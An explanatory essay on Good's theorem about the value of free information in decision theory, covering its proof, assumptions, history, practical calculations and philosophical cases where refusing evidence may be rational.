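In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B. The agent thinks they are equally likely to win. She can bet on A, bet on B or not bet. A winning bet gains 1 and a losing bet loses 2, so either bet has an expected value of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −1/2, and her best option is not to bet.

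She can also hear an accurate weather report before deciding. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. She can then back whichever horse the forecast favours, with an expected value of 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4.

The table shows why hearing the report helps. Each entry is the probability of the report multiplied by the expected value of the act given that report.

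| | Rain | Sunshine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 1/8 | −5/8 | −1/2 |
| Bet on B | −5/8 | 1/8 | −1/2 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent who chooses now has to pick one row, and the best row total is 0. If the agent hears the report first, it can pick the best entry in each column, which gives 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

The general proof works the same way. Let g(a, E) be the probability of observing E multiplied by the expected utility of act *a* given E. Then:

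value of choosing now = maximum over acts a of [sum over E of g(a, E)]

value of choosing after observing = sum over E of [maximum over acts a of g(a, E)]

Let *a\** be the act that is best now. For each observation E, the highest value of g(a, E) is at least g(a\*, E), because *a\** is still an option. Summing these inequalities over all observations shows that the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums, which is Good's theorem. The two values are equal only if one act is best, or tied for best, whatever the agent observes.

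In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government choosing a tax regime to maximise the nation's total income. If the government can pick the best regime for each state separately, the total cannot be lower than under any single national regime.

The theorem is about averages. A quarter of the time, an agent who hears the weather report will still lose 2, when she would have lost nothing by staying out. Good also addressed the objection that Ayer had asked about using evidence one already has, whereas the theorem is about getting more. He replied that consulting one's own records is itself an observation, and is worth doing if it takes negligible effort.

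### What the proof assumes

Good's proof relies on several assumptions, some of which later writers made explicit:

1. The agent has precise credences, maximises expected utility, and is certain that she will still do so after the observation.
2. She is certain that she will update by conditionalization. Neth points out that it isn't enough for her to conditionalize in fact, since the proof uses her present expectations about how she will update.
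3. The possible observations form an evidence partition.
4. The observation is free. It takes no money, time or opportunity, and it leaves her with the same acts and the same consequences. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
5. The state of the world is independent of which act she chooses. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds for causal decision theory if the observation only tells her about the state, but that it fails for evidential decision theory.
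6. Her utilities stay the same when she learns.
7. She is deciding what she herself will learn. Good showed in 1974 that the argument does not carry over to deciding whether someone else should learn something before choosing.

If one of these assumptions fails, it can be rational to refuse free information.

### Earlier proofs and a more general one

Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a similar argument in 1931. Torsell illustrates it with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue ones land heads 30% of the time, and the average chance of heads is 50%. A bettor stakes £1 at even odds on each of 100 tosses, choosing heads or tails each time. If she can't see the colours, she should expect to break even. If she can, she will bet on heads for the 40 red coins and tails for the 60 blue ones, and should expect to win £24 from each group.

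Hosiasson first argued that the informed bettor would actually win at least as much as an uninformed one if the coins landed heads exactly as often as their probabilities suggest. She was not satisfied with relying on this condition, so she gave another argument, based on expected winnings. It is close to Good's, but it applies to a series of similar bets rather than to decisions in general.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, had already proved a version of this result in a note that remained unpublished for sixty years. Hosiasson credited Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" but not the note, so she may never have seen it. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey (1990) shows that the expected payoff of an agent's best act, plotted against her credence in some unknown proposition, is a curve that bends upwards, like the one for the value of a belief state in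 a POMDP. If evidence will move her to one of two points on the curve, its value is the vertical gap, at her present credence, between the curve and the straight line joining those points.

In Ramsey's version, all relevant evidence has some value because the agent can adjust her act by tiny amounts, as an investor can adjust a stake. But the bettor at the races has only three options. A report that raised one horse's chances to 60% would be relevant but have no value, because it would leave her best option unchanged.

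The statistician Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and Good cited earlier partial versions by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Dennis Lindley (1965). The result was repeatedly rediscovered partly because it didn't belong clearly to one field. Ayer's puzzle was about the meaning of probability, and Good thought his main contribution was to connect the puzzle to rational choice.

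Skyrms extends the theorem to learning that does not come as a definite proposition. For example, someone who glimpses a horse in poor light may become more confident that it is lame without being able to state exactly what she has learned. Skyrms assumes only that the agent satisfies a condition he calls M:

present credence in q, given that her later credences will be pr\* = pr\*(q)

If she supposes that she will end up 80% confident that the horse is lame, she should be 80% confident, on that supposition, that it is. Her present credence is therefore the average of the credences she might end up with. Because Ramsey's curve bends upwards, her average payoff after learning is at least as high as her present one.

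An agent who is certain she will conditionalize on a partition automatically satisfies M. Ulysses does not, because he expects the sirens to convince him that the rocks are safe. Skyrms also notes that an agent who violates M would accept some set of bets, some offered today and some tomorrow, that loses her money whatever happens. M can also cover an agent who changes her mind simply by thinking, because it does not refer to observation.

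### Working out what to pay

The weather report's value of information is 1/4, which is also the most the bettor should pay for it. If she paid 1/4, she would gain 3/4 on a winning bet and lose 9/4 on a losing one. Her expected value would be 3/4 × 3/4 − 1/4 × 9/4 = 0, the same as not betting.

Decision analysts distinguish the *value of perfect information*, the gain from learning the true state for certain, from the *value of sample information*, the gain from an observation that may leave some doubt. If the bettor could learn which horse would win, she would back it and gain 1, so perfect information is worth 1 to her. The weather report is sample information and is worth a quarter as much.

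A planner can rarely buy perfect information, but *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes the value of such information as an upper bound on what the planner should spend on any survey. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, made the same point in a 1966 paper by imagining an offer from a clairvoyant. The paper works through the case of a company bidding for a contract and is reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984).

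The lowest bid wins. The company thinks that its own cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information it should bid 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard calculated what a clairvoyant could add:

| What the clairvoyant reveals | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
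| The company's own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The rival bid's range is only twice as wide as the cost's, but learning the bid is worth 27 times as much. If the company knows the rival bid, it can win whenever it wants to by bidding slightly less. If it knows only its own cost, it can avoid unprofitable bids but still can't tell whether it will win. Learning both is worth more than the sum of their separate values, so it can be a mistake to value each piece of information by itself and add the results.

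The company should hire accountants to estimate its cost only if their fee is well below 1/96, because they will know less than a clairvoyant. In general, the agent makes an observation only if its value minus its cost is positive. Lecture slides from Linköping University call this difference the net gain of sampling and use it to choose a sample size.

For example, suppose the bettor can't get the weather report but can consult tipsters who each name the right horse 3/4 of the time, independently of one another, and charge 0.15. If she has to decide in advance how many to consult, the calculation is:

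| Tipsters | Value of their tips | Total fee | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

She should consult two, although four would give her better information. If she could buy tips one at a time, she might do even better by deciding after each one whether to buy another, as in the tiger problem.

This subtraction works only when the value and the fee are in the same units. If losing money hurts the bettor more as she gets poorer, she should subtract the fee from each outcome before converting them to utilities. The most she should pay is then the fee at which buying the report and acting on it has the same expected utility as acting without it.

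### More information can be worth less

Information gain can't replace these calculations, because the observation with the largest gain may not be the most useful. The weather report reduces the bettor's entropy about the winner from 1 bit to 0.81, a gain of 0.19 bits. Watching someone toss a fair coin would give her a full bit, but it would be worth nothing to her because the coin has no bearing on the race.

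Counting only information about the winner excludes the coin but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a stable hand has a 20% chance of knowing which horse will win and otherwise admits to knowing nothing.

| Observation | Bits gained | Value to the bettor |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated coin toss | 1 | 0 |
| Report that raises one horse to 2/3 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Weather report, which raises one horse to 3/4 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
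| Stable hand | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Clairvoyant | 1 | 1 |

The stable hand provides slightly more information about the winner than the weather report does, but the weather report is worth more. The value of a bit also depends on the stakes. If every stake were a hundred times larger, the weather report would still provide 0.19 bits but would be worth 25.

Even so, many experimenters choose observations by information gain. In *Bayesian experimental design*, which builds on a 1956 proposal by Lindley, a researcher estimates how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty about the quantity under study, and runs the one with the largest expected reduction. One good reason to do this is that the value of the results for later decisions can be impossible to calculate, even in principle. A drug trial, for example, may inform doctors, regulators and other researchers for decades, and nobody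 can list all their decisions in advance, let alone the payoffs.

Information gain also exactly measures the value of information in one kind of decision. Suppose the bettor must announce a credence for each horse, and her payoff is the base-2 logarithm of the credence she gave the winner. Without the weather report, she should announce 1/2 for each and receive −1. With it, she should announce 3/4 and 1/4, for an expected payoff of −0.81. The report is therefore worth 0.19, the number of bits it provides. A scientist whose job is to publish accurate probabilities is in much the same position. A bettor with three options and known payoffs should instead calculate the value of the report directly.

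### The epistemic term in active inference

*Active inference*, a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience and now has uses in robotics and machine learning, makes information gain part of every decision. An active-inference agent chooses the actions with the lowest *expected free energy*:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

The agent's preferences are represented as a probability distribution that gives higher probability to the observations it prefers. Pragmatic value is the average logarithm of these probabilities over the observations the agent expects. Epistemic value is the amount of information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference (2020)* notes that an agent with no preferences would maximise only information gain.

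Supporters like the formula because it puts reward and information in the same units. They can also point to experiments in which the epistemic term led agents to reduce their uncertainty before seeking rewards, which often improved their performance (cited in Wei, 2024, *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*).

An ideal POMDP agent explores without an epistemic term, so Wei asks what the term does. The standard active-inference agent plans as if it would never update its beliefs on later observations. At the races, such an agent would expect its credence to still be 1/2 when it chose a bet, so it would see no use for the weather report. The epistemic term compensates for this planning flaw by giving the agent a reason to listen to the report.

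Wei also proves that, given the stakes and the time horizon, the benefit of planning for the next observation is at most proportional to the square root of the information gain. An observation that provides almost no information therefore can't be very valuable. This supports using information gain to discard useless observations, but not to rank the rest, since an observation can provide plenty of information and still be worthless.

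Wei's main theorem compares agents that plan in this flawed way with and without the epistemic term. It puts an upper limit on how far each falls short of the ideal agent. The limit is lower with the term, but that does not guarantee a smaller shortfall. Wei also assumes that every observation provides at least 2 natural units of information (nearly 3 bits), whereas the horse race and the tiger problem each have only 1 bit to learn. The theorem makes the epistemic term a plausible correction, but doesn't show that it helps in small problems like these.

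The term can also distract the agent, just as a bonus for certainty would keep an agent listening for the tiger behind locked doors. Wei avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's preferences are strong enough to outweigh the attraction of more information, but acknowledges that a designer may find it hard to know in advance how strong they must be.

A newer version, sophisticated active inference, plans for later belief updates. Its pragmatic term already includes the practical value of information, so the epistemic term adds an extra reward rather than correcting an omission. The designer can reduce the epistemic term's influence by making the agent's preferences sharper. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* considers the limit in which preferences become infinitely sharp, assuming that the agent knows how its actions change the world and updates its beliefs exactly.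 In that limit, the sophisticated agent maximises reward over any finite number of steps, while the standard agent does so only one step ahead. There is therefore little reason to keep the epistemic term in an agent that can plan for later belief updates, unless its designer wants knowledge as well as reward.

### Evidence for its own sake

Good's theorem gives the bettor no reason to listen to the weather report after betting has closed. Many people would say she still has a reason, because she would know more about the race. Graham Oddie supports this view by adapting Good's proof in *Conditionalization, Cogency, and Cognitive Value* (1997). Like Greaves and Wallace, he treats credences as acts and closeness to the truth as their payoff.

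Suppose the agent measures accuracy with a proper scoring rule, so that she always expects her own credences to score best. Whatever she learns, her best "act" is to hold the credences that conditionalization gives her. Her expected accuracy after learning is again a sum of maxima, so it is at least as high as her expected accuracy now.

A simple measure of inaccuracy is the squared gap between her credence that A will win and the truth, counted as 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. With a credence of 1/2, the squared gap is 0.25 whichever horse wins. After the weather report, the expected squared gap is 3/4 × 1/16 + 1/4 × 9/16, or about 0.19. She should therefore expect the report to make her credence more accurate even if she can't bet.

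The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that nobody has reason to count blades of grass, although counting them would make anyone's beliefs about a lawn more accurate. A person could also decline a neighbour's offer to tell her the number without being irrational, so Oddie's defenders can't answer the objection by replying that counting takes time.

The coin toss raises the same difficulty. Seeing how the coin landed would reduce the squared gap for that question from 0.25 to 0, four times the improvement the weather report brings for the race. An agent who valued all accuracy equally would prefer to hear about the coin. She could give more weight to the questions that matter to her, but then her reason for gathering evidence would come from her interests as well as the value of accuracy.

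Oddie's argument is more convincing for an agent who already cares about a question, since it shows that she should expect free evidence to bring her closer to the answer. Kelly's objection applies to seeking evidence, but an agent should still respond to evidence she already has. If the neighbour tells her the number of blades of grass anyway, and she has no reason to doubt him, she should believe him however little she cares about the lawn.

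## Recognising when free information is better refused

Good's proof is valid, so refusing free information can be right only when one of the proof's premises doesn't hold for the agent. Philosophers have found such a case for nearly every premise. A defender of the rule "look before choosing" can always reply that the agent in the case is irrational, or that the case misdescribes evidence, so the rule still holds for ideal agents. This reply works against only some of the cases. It also gives little help to an agent who knows that a premise doesn't hold for her and still has to decide whether to look.

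### Evidence that overlaps

Good assumes that the possible observations form an evidence partition, so no two of them can be true together. Ahmed and Salow describe an observation that violates this assumption, using Timothy Williamson's example of a clock. The clock has a blank face and a single hand, which is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions. A glance locates the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it is at 52, she learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These two pieces of evidence overlap, because both are true when the hand is at 52 or 53.

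Someone offers her two bets at 60 cents each. ODD pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and EVEN pays $1 if it is at an even number. Before she looks, each bet loses 10 cents on average, so she should decline both. Now suppose she looks first and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions left open are even, so her credence in "even" is 2/3. EVEN now seems worth about 67 cents, so she buys it and loses. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand is, because the numbers on either side of an odd number are even, and vice versa. She can therefore work out beforehand that she is certain to lose 60 cents if she looks.

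Ahmed and Salow conclude that she can receive evidence without knowing which evidence she has received, so she can't rely on noticing what she has learned to avoid the problem. Only a hand at 53 produces the evidence "52, 53 or 54". If she knew that this was her evidence, she could infer the hand's exact position, but a glance at a blank clock can't be that informative.

Ahmed and Salow need only show that it is not obvious whether an agent can always tell what her evidence is, though many people would say that she can. This is enough because the advice to look before choosing was meant to be a platitude. They answer the objection that nobody can act on credences she cannot identify by arguing that a dog can rationally follow a trail without knowing that it has beliefs. They also change the example so that the agent does know which bet she will want. Suppose she sees the hand for slightly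 longer when it is at an odd number, and the extra time lets her locate it exactly but is too short for her to notice. She will then favour ODD whatever she sees, and will win 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents the other half.

A more practical objection is that a real glance would make her most confident in the true position. With a credence of 0.8 in that position and 0.1 in each neighbour, she would choose the winning bet. The trap works only if each neighbour gets a credence above 1/4. For example, it would still work with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and bets at 55 cents. Slightly better eyesight would therefore remove the problem.

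Das's *The Value of Biased Information* gives a case that does not depend on blurred vision. An agent is about to look at a wall and smell it. Her credence is 0.99 that the wall is red and made of sandalwood, 0.005 that it is made of sandalwood but is white and lit by a red light, and 0.005 that it is red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. She has ruled out both tricks being used at once.

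Das assumes that perception can give her evidence about the wall itself, and that this evidence is always true. If there is no trick, she learns that the wall is red sandalwood. If the light is a trick, she learns only that it is sandalwood. That rules out the perfumed wall, so her credence in "red sandalwood" rises to 0.99 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.995. The perfume trick has the same effect. Her credence will therefore rise whether or not the claim is true.

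Suppose the agent can take either 0.9925 for certain or a gamble that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. The gamble is worth 0.99 to her now, so she should take the certain amount. Once she has entered the room, she will prefer the gamble in every case, so she should choose before going in. Das proves that whenever an agent is certain that an inquiry will raise her credence in some claim, there is a possible choice for which she should refuse the inquiry.

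A defender of Good can reply that her evidence is only how the wall looks and smells. All three walls look red and smell of sandalwood, so her credence would stay at 0.99 and she would still take the certain amount. This reply preserves the rule, but it depends on a contested theory of evidence, on which seeing a red wall never by itself establishes that the wall is red.

Overlapping evidence is often harmless. Das reports that the economist John Geanakoplos proved in 1989 that free information is safe under three conditions. The agent's evidence must be true. Whenever the evidence establishes something, it must also establish that the evidence establishes it. And if two possible pieces of evidence overlap, one must contain the other. Neighbouring positions on the clock break the last condition, and so do "it is sandalwood" and "it is red".

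### Doubting one's own updating

Good's argument also assumes that the agent is certain she will conditionalize. In the race between horses A and B, the weather report is worth 1/4 to a bettor who interprets it correctly. Suppose that with probability *e* she misreads it and backs the wrong horse. That horse has a 1/4 chance of winning, so her bet is worth 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 2 = −5/4.

value of listening = (1 − e)/4 − 5e/4 = (1 − 6e)/4

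With a 10% chance of misreading, the report is still worth 0.10. If the chance is 1/6, the report is worth nothing, and if it is higher, she should bet or decline without hearing the report.

Neth illustrates this with a fair coin tossed twice. A bettor can bet on the second toss, gaining 1 if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong, or decline to bet. The first toss tells her nothing about the second, so seeing it cannot help her. But she might commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then make a bet with an expected value of −1/2, so if the chance of this error is *e*, watching the first toss lowers her expected payoff by *e*/2. In a second example, the coin may be biased, so the first toss is useful evidence, but she may give it too much weight. With the bets in this example, she should avoid watching the first toss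 if the chance of overreacting exceeds 1/7.

Neth also proves that any doubt, however slight, makes it right to refuse free information in some choice. The proof constructs a bet that the agent will take only if she makes the mistake. Suppose the bettor at the races might overreact to a forecast of rain and become 90% confident in A, when she should be 75% confident. Her only option besides staying out is a bet that gains 1 if A wins and loses 4 otherwise, which is worth taking only if her credence in A is above 80%. The forecast can only make her worse off. She would stay out without it, and she will still stay out if she interprets it correctly, but if she overreacts she will take a bet whose expected value is −1/4 by her present credences.

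This theorem assumes that her errors are unrelated to which act is actually best. A clairvoyant who sees one toss and foresees the next would also depart from conditionalization, but would benefit from doing so. Neth shows that, under the same assumption, doubts about updating can never raise the value of information, though they may lower it very little. For example, the weather report is still worth 0.235 to a bettor with a 1% chance of misreading it.

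The agent who decides whether to look need not be irrational. She may in fact always conditionalize while allowing that she might not, and she would be unwise to rule out a stroke, a drug or a common fallacy. Neth adds that if she started with zero credence in such failures, she could never come to suspect them by conditionalizing, whatever she learned. Blaming the agent's irrationality therefore doesn't defend the rule in this case. Certainty that one will conditionalize is also the premise that ordinary agents are most likely to break.

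Neth uses the same idea to explain several familiar habits. A patient may decline a blood test because she expects to read a worrying trend into a small change within the normal range. Teachers hide students' names when marking, and some investors avoid checking their shares every day. A person may avoid a social media feed, even if everything in it is true, because its designers chose the content to influence her. Neth acknowledges rival explanations, such as fear of bad news, and has no conclusive argument against them.

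Neth notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 model of how to make AI agents defer to humans also relies on the assumption that information never has negative value. That assumption might not hold for an agent that is unsure how it would interpret the humans' guidance.

### Looking inside Newcomb's boxes

The theorem also requires the state of the world to be independent of both the agent's act and the looking. Good's definition of a free observation already excludes looking that changes the state, as when Costello lit the match. Cases are harder when an act is evidence about a state it doesn't influence. Neth cites Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz (1980) and Patrick Maher (1990) on how Good's argument fails, under both evidential and causal decision theory, if acts and states are not independent.

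Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If she follows evidential decision theory and looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents and taking both gets her an extra $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, including about people who look, it will usually have predicted this and left the box empty, so she expects $11,000 if she looks. If she does not look, she will take only the opaque box and expect $990,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to keep the box shut.

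Causal decision theorists can say that this discredits evidential decision theory and leaves Good's rule intact. Under their theory she takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so looking does no harm. But Das notes that they too must reject the rule in some cases where the states causally depend on the acts, and cites an example about buying armour that Wlodek Rabinowicz and Arif Ahmed discuss.

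A different reply is to stop choosing afresh after each observation. An *updateless* agent uses its original credences to pick a policy before observing anything, then follows that policy whatever it sees. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory of this kind in 2009. In the Newcomb case, the agent could adopt the policy of taking only the opaque box, whatever the box contains. If the predictor forecasts policies with 99% accuracy, the agent expects $990,000 whether or not it looks. Learning cannot hurt such an agent, because one of its available policies is to act exactly as it would have without looking.

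Critics object to what the policy requires her to do afterwards. In most cases she must leave behind $1,000 that she can see is hers to take. In the remaining 1% she can see that the opaque box is empty, but must still take only that box and get nothing. A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging is a starker example. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid it $100 on tails. On tails, it asks for the $100. A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, so an updateless agent pays on tails, even though she knows that the coin has already landed and that paying will gain her nothing.

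Philosophers had debated a similar proposal, Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, in which an agent carries out her earlier plan even if she would now prefer something else. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, note that resolute choice would rescue the rule, though "somewhat trivially". According to Ahmed and Salow, Brian Hedden holds that the requirements of practical rationality apply to an agent at each moment and not to her life as a whole, so having made a plan earlier does not rationally require her to follow it now.

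Judged from before the observation, the policy is clearly better to have. Whether it is rational to follow it afterwards is disputed. An agent who doubts she would follow it should leave the box shut, treating her later choice as something to predict, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast.

### Giving extra weight to the worst case

Good's agent maximises expected utility. Many people do not, and the standard evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Campbell-Moore and Salow use a version with 100 equally likely tickets:

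| Ticket drawn | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 is safe, but prefer L4 to L3. No assignment of utilities to money can justify both preferences. L1 and L2 differ only on the first eleven tickets, where L1 matches L3 and L2 matches L4.

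The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such preferences with a theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*. The agent starts with the worst outcome of an act and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², improvements count for less, so the worst case counts for more. With r(x) = x² and utility equal to dollars, L1 scores 1,000 and L2 scores 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.10. L3 scores 12.10 and L4 scores 20, so the theory allows both popular preferences.

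Suppose this agent has to choose between L1 and L2, and can first find out whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, L2 will score (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and she will switch to it. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Looking therefore amounts to choosing L2, which she currently values at $9.90 less than L1, so she should be willing to pay up to that amount to stay ignorant. As Buchak explains, relevant evidence nearly always carries some risk of leading the agent to a worse act than she would otherwise have chosen. In expected utility theory the potential benefits always outweigh this risk, but for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes they may not.

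Many decision theorists conclude that such preferences are irrational, because a bookmaker could charge the agent for withholding free information when she could have had the same gamble for nothing by looking and then choosing the same way. Ahmed and Salow collect several responses, without endorsing them: such bookmakers don't exist, she could avoid them if they did, and she never really had the free option because she knew that she would switch after looking. Neth adds that expected utility theory also requires agents who doubt their own updating to refuse free information, so the fact that rival theories sometimes require this is a weak objection to them. The objection still has some force, since Buchak's agent refuses even if she is certain that she will reason perfectly.

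Buchak suggested, as a compromise, that avoiding evidence might serve an agent's practical goals and still be epistemically wrong. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this. They consider an agent who wants only an accurate credence in some hypothesis, and who takes the same attitude to risk in pursuing that goal as she does in pursuing practical ones. In their example her credence is 0.65, and the evidence is equally likely to raise it to 0.70 or lower it to 0.60.

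Campbell-Moore and Salow use an accuracy score by which an agent with the risk function r(x) = x² always expects her own credence to do best. The score is minus the squared gap between credence and truth, divided by the credence or by one minus the credence, whichever is larger. Her risk-weighted score is −0.455 if she avoids the evidence and −0.470 if she gathers it, so she should avoid it even for the sake of accuracy. The effect arises when the evidence is weak. Even this agent would welcome evidence that settled the question, since it could not mislead her. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether to give up this kind of risk-avoidance or the duty to gather evidence.

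### Credences that spread out

Expected utility theory also gives the agent a single credence in each proposition. Some philosophers allow *imprecise credences*, which they represent by a set of probability functions, as if the agent were a committee whose members disagreed. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows how free evidence can cause problems for such an agent.

Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone will choose an urn by tossing a fair coin and draw a marble from it at random. A bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 1/2 however the colours are divided, so the bet's expected value is 1 and she should take it.

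She can first learn which urn the coin selected. If it selected urn X, the chance of black depends only on how many black marbles are in X, so her credence spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range between 0 and 1. The same happens if it selected urn Y. Statisticians call this *dilation*. The value of the bet now ranges from −1 to 3.

Suppose the agent follows a rule called gamma-maximin, which selects the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Before she learns which urn it is, the bet is worth 1. Once she learns, the bet's lowest expected utility is −1, so she will refuse it and get 0. She should therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

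Each member of the committee would want the information if she alone controlled the later bet. A member who thinks that all the black marbles are in X would bet on X and refuse on Y, for an expected gain of 1.5. But she knows that the committee will refuse the bet in both cases, so she votes against getting the information.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if every member ranks some other option above it. They prove that under this rule learning free evidence is always permissible, though paying to avoid it may be permissible too. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better, so they weaken the principle to say that rationality should never require an agent to pay for ignorance. This guarantee is modest, since in the urn case the rule lets her pay up to 1.5 to avoid the evidence, which is more than the bet is worth.

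Defenders of precise credences can easily reply that the label on the urn gives no evidence about its contents, so a credence of 1/2 should stay at 1/2. Another response keeps the imprecision but lets the agent ignore the evidence. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even relevant information, because doing so prevents dilation. An agent who can ignore information doesn't need to pay to avoid hearing it. The case therefore counts against particular rules for imprecise credences more than against looking at free evidence.

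### Infinitely many possible observations

Good's inequality sums over finitely many possible observations. With infinitely many, it also needs *countable additivity*, the premise that, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. A lottery that gives every whole number an equal chance violates this premise, because each number has probability zero but some number is certain to win. Some probability theorists accept such lotteries and require additivity only for finite lists. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have shown that agents whose credences violate countable additivity can have reason to avoid free information.

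For example, an agent might have a credence of 1/2 in a hypothesis H and be able to observe a number. If H is true, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If H is false, the number comes from the lottery that treats all whole numbers alike. Every number she could see has a positive probability if H is true and zero probability if H is false, so she knows in advance that she will become certain of H.

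Suppose she is offered a bet that gains 1 if H is true and loses 2 if it is false. At her present credence of 1/2, the bet is worth −1/2, so she should decline it. She would accept it after seeing the number, so she should refuse to look. Good's proof fails here because her present credence is not the average of the credences she might end up with, which are all 1.

It is reasonable to blame the credences here. If the lottery stopped at a million, any number from 20 upwards would count against H, and looking would be safe again. An agent with a finite list of possible observations never faces this problem. It matters mainly to someone who builds a model that gives every number an equal chance and relies on it to decide which data to collect.

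### When knowing has a price

Some information can leave the person who gets it worse off, even when nobody charges for it. Suppose a car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth $6,000 to its owner and $8,000 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth $1,000 to the owner and $2,000 to a buyer. Competing buyers offer whatever the car is worth to them on average. The owner can have the car inspected for free but cannot prove the result to anyone.

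If the seller can't tell whether her car is good or bad, and buyers know this, they will offer $5,000 and she will sell. If they know that she has had it inspected, they will realise that she would accept $5,000 only if the car were bad. They will therefore offer $2,000, and she will keep a good car and sell a bad one.

| What the owner does | What buyers offer | Her average outcome |
|---|---|---|
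| Stays ignorant | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Inspects in secret | $5,000 | $5,500 |
| Inspects openly | $2,000 | $4,000 |

The knowledge itself is worth $500 to her. The loss comes from the buyers' reaction, and she can avoid it only by staying ignorant or by hiding what she knows. Her case does not contradict Good's theorem, because the inspection changes the offers available to her. To work out whether an agent should look, a modeller should include other people's responses in the outcome of looking.

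Holding a belief can also make someone worse off. Bradley and Steele imagine someone deciding whether to read a detective novel or go for a walk when a friend offers to reveal the murderer. Knowing the answer would spoil the novel, which lowers the utility of reading it. If the unspoiled novel is worth 10 to her, the spoiled one 4 and the walk 6, hearing the answer reduces the value of her best option from 10 to 6. Similarly, a person might decline a test for an untreatable disease because she would live more happily without the result. If treatment is possible, she should weigh the distress against the value of a better choice, just as she would weigh a fee.

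### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing the advice to look first with *Conditionality*, the advice to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". Suppose an agent can bet on heads or tails, and the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. She can bet on heads whatever the weather, on tails whatever the weather, on heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or on tails if it rains and heads if it doesn't. She already had the first two options, so by her present preferences the best of the four is at least as good as the best of those two.

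The proof does not involve evidence or updating. It requires only that the agent can rank her options consistently enough to score them on a single scale, which Buchak's agents can do too. The answers to the question must form a partition, but for a simpler reason than in Good's theorem. If the answers overlap, the instructions attached to them can conflict. Someone told to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive cannot follow both instructions when the car is Japanese and has four-wheel drive.

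She can also make her bet depend on the answer without learning it. At the races, the bettor who might misread the forecast can leave an order with a bookmaker to back A if it predicts rain and B if it predicts sunshine. The order is worth 1/4 no matter how likely she is to misread the forecast herself. Someone facing the blank clock can tell a machine that detects the hand's position to buy ODD if it is odd and EVEN if it is even, and is certain to win 40 cents. If she looks at the clock herself, her bet also depends on the position, but she buys EVEN when it is odd and ODD when it is even.

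The rule keeps the Allais agent safe but gains her nothing. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 12–100, so making her choice depend on whether she has one of those tickets can't give her anything better than L1, which she can order in advance. In the urn case, she can likewise order the bet on black before anyone names the urn.

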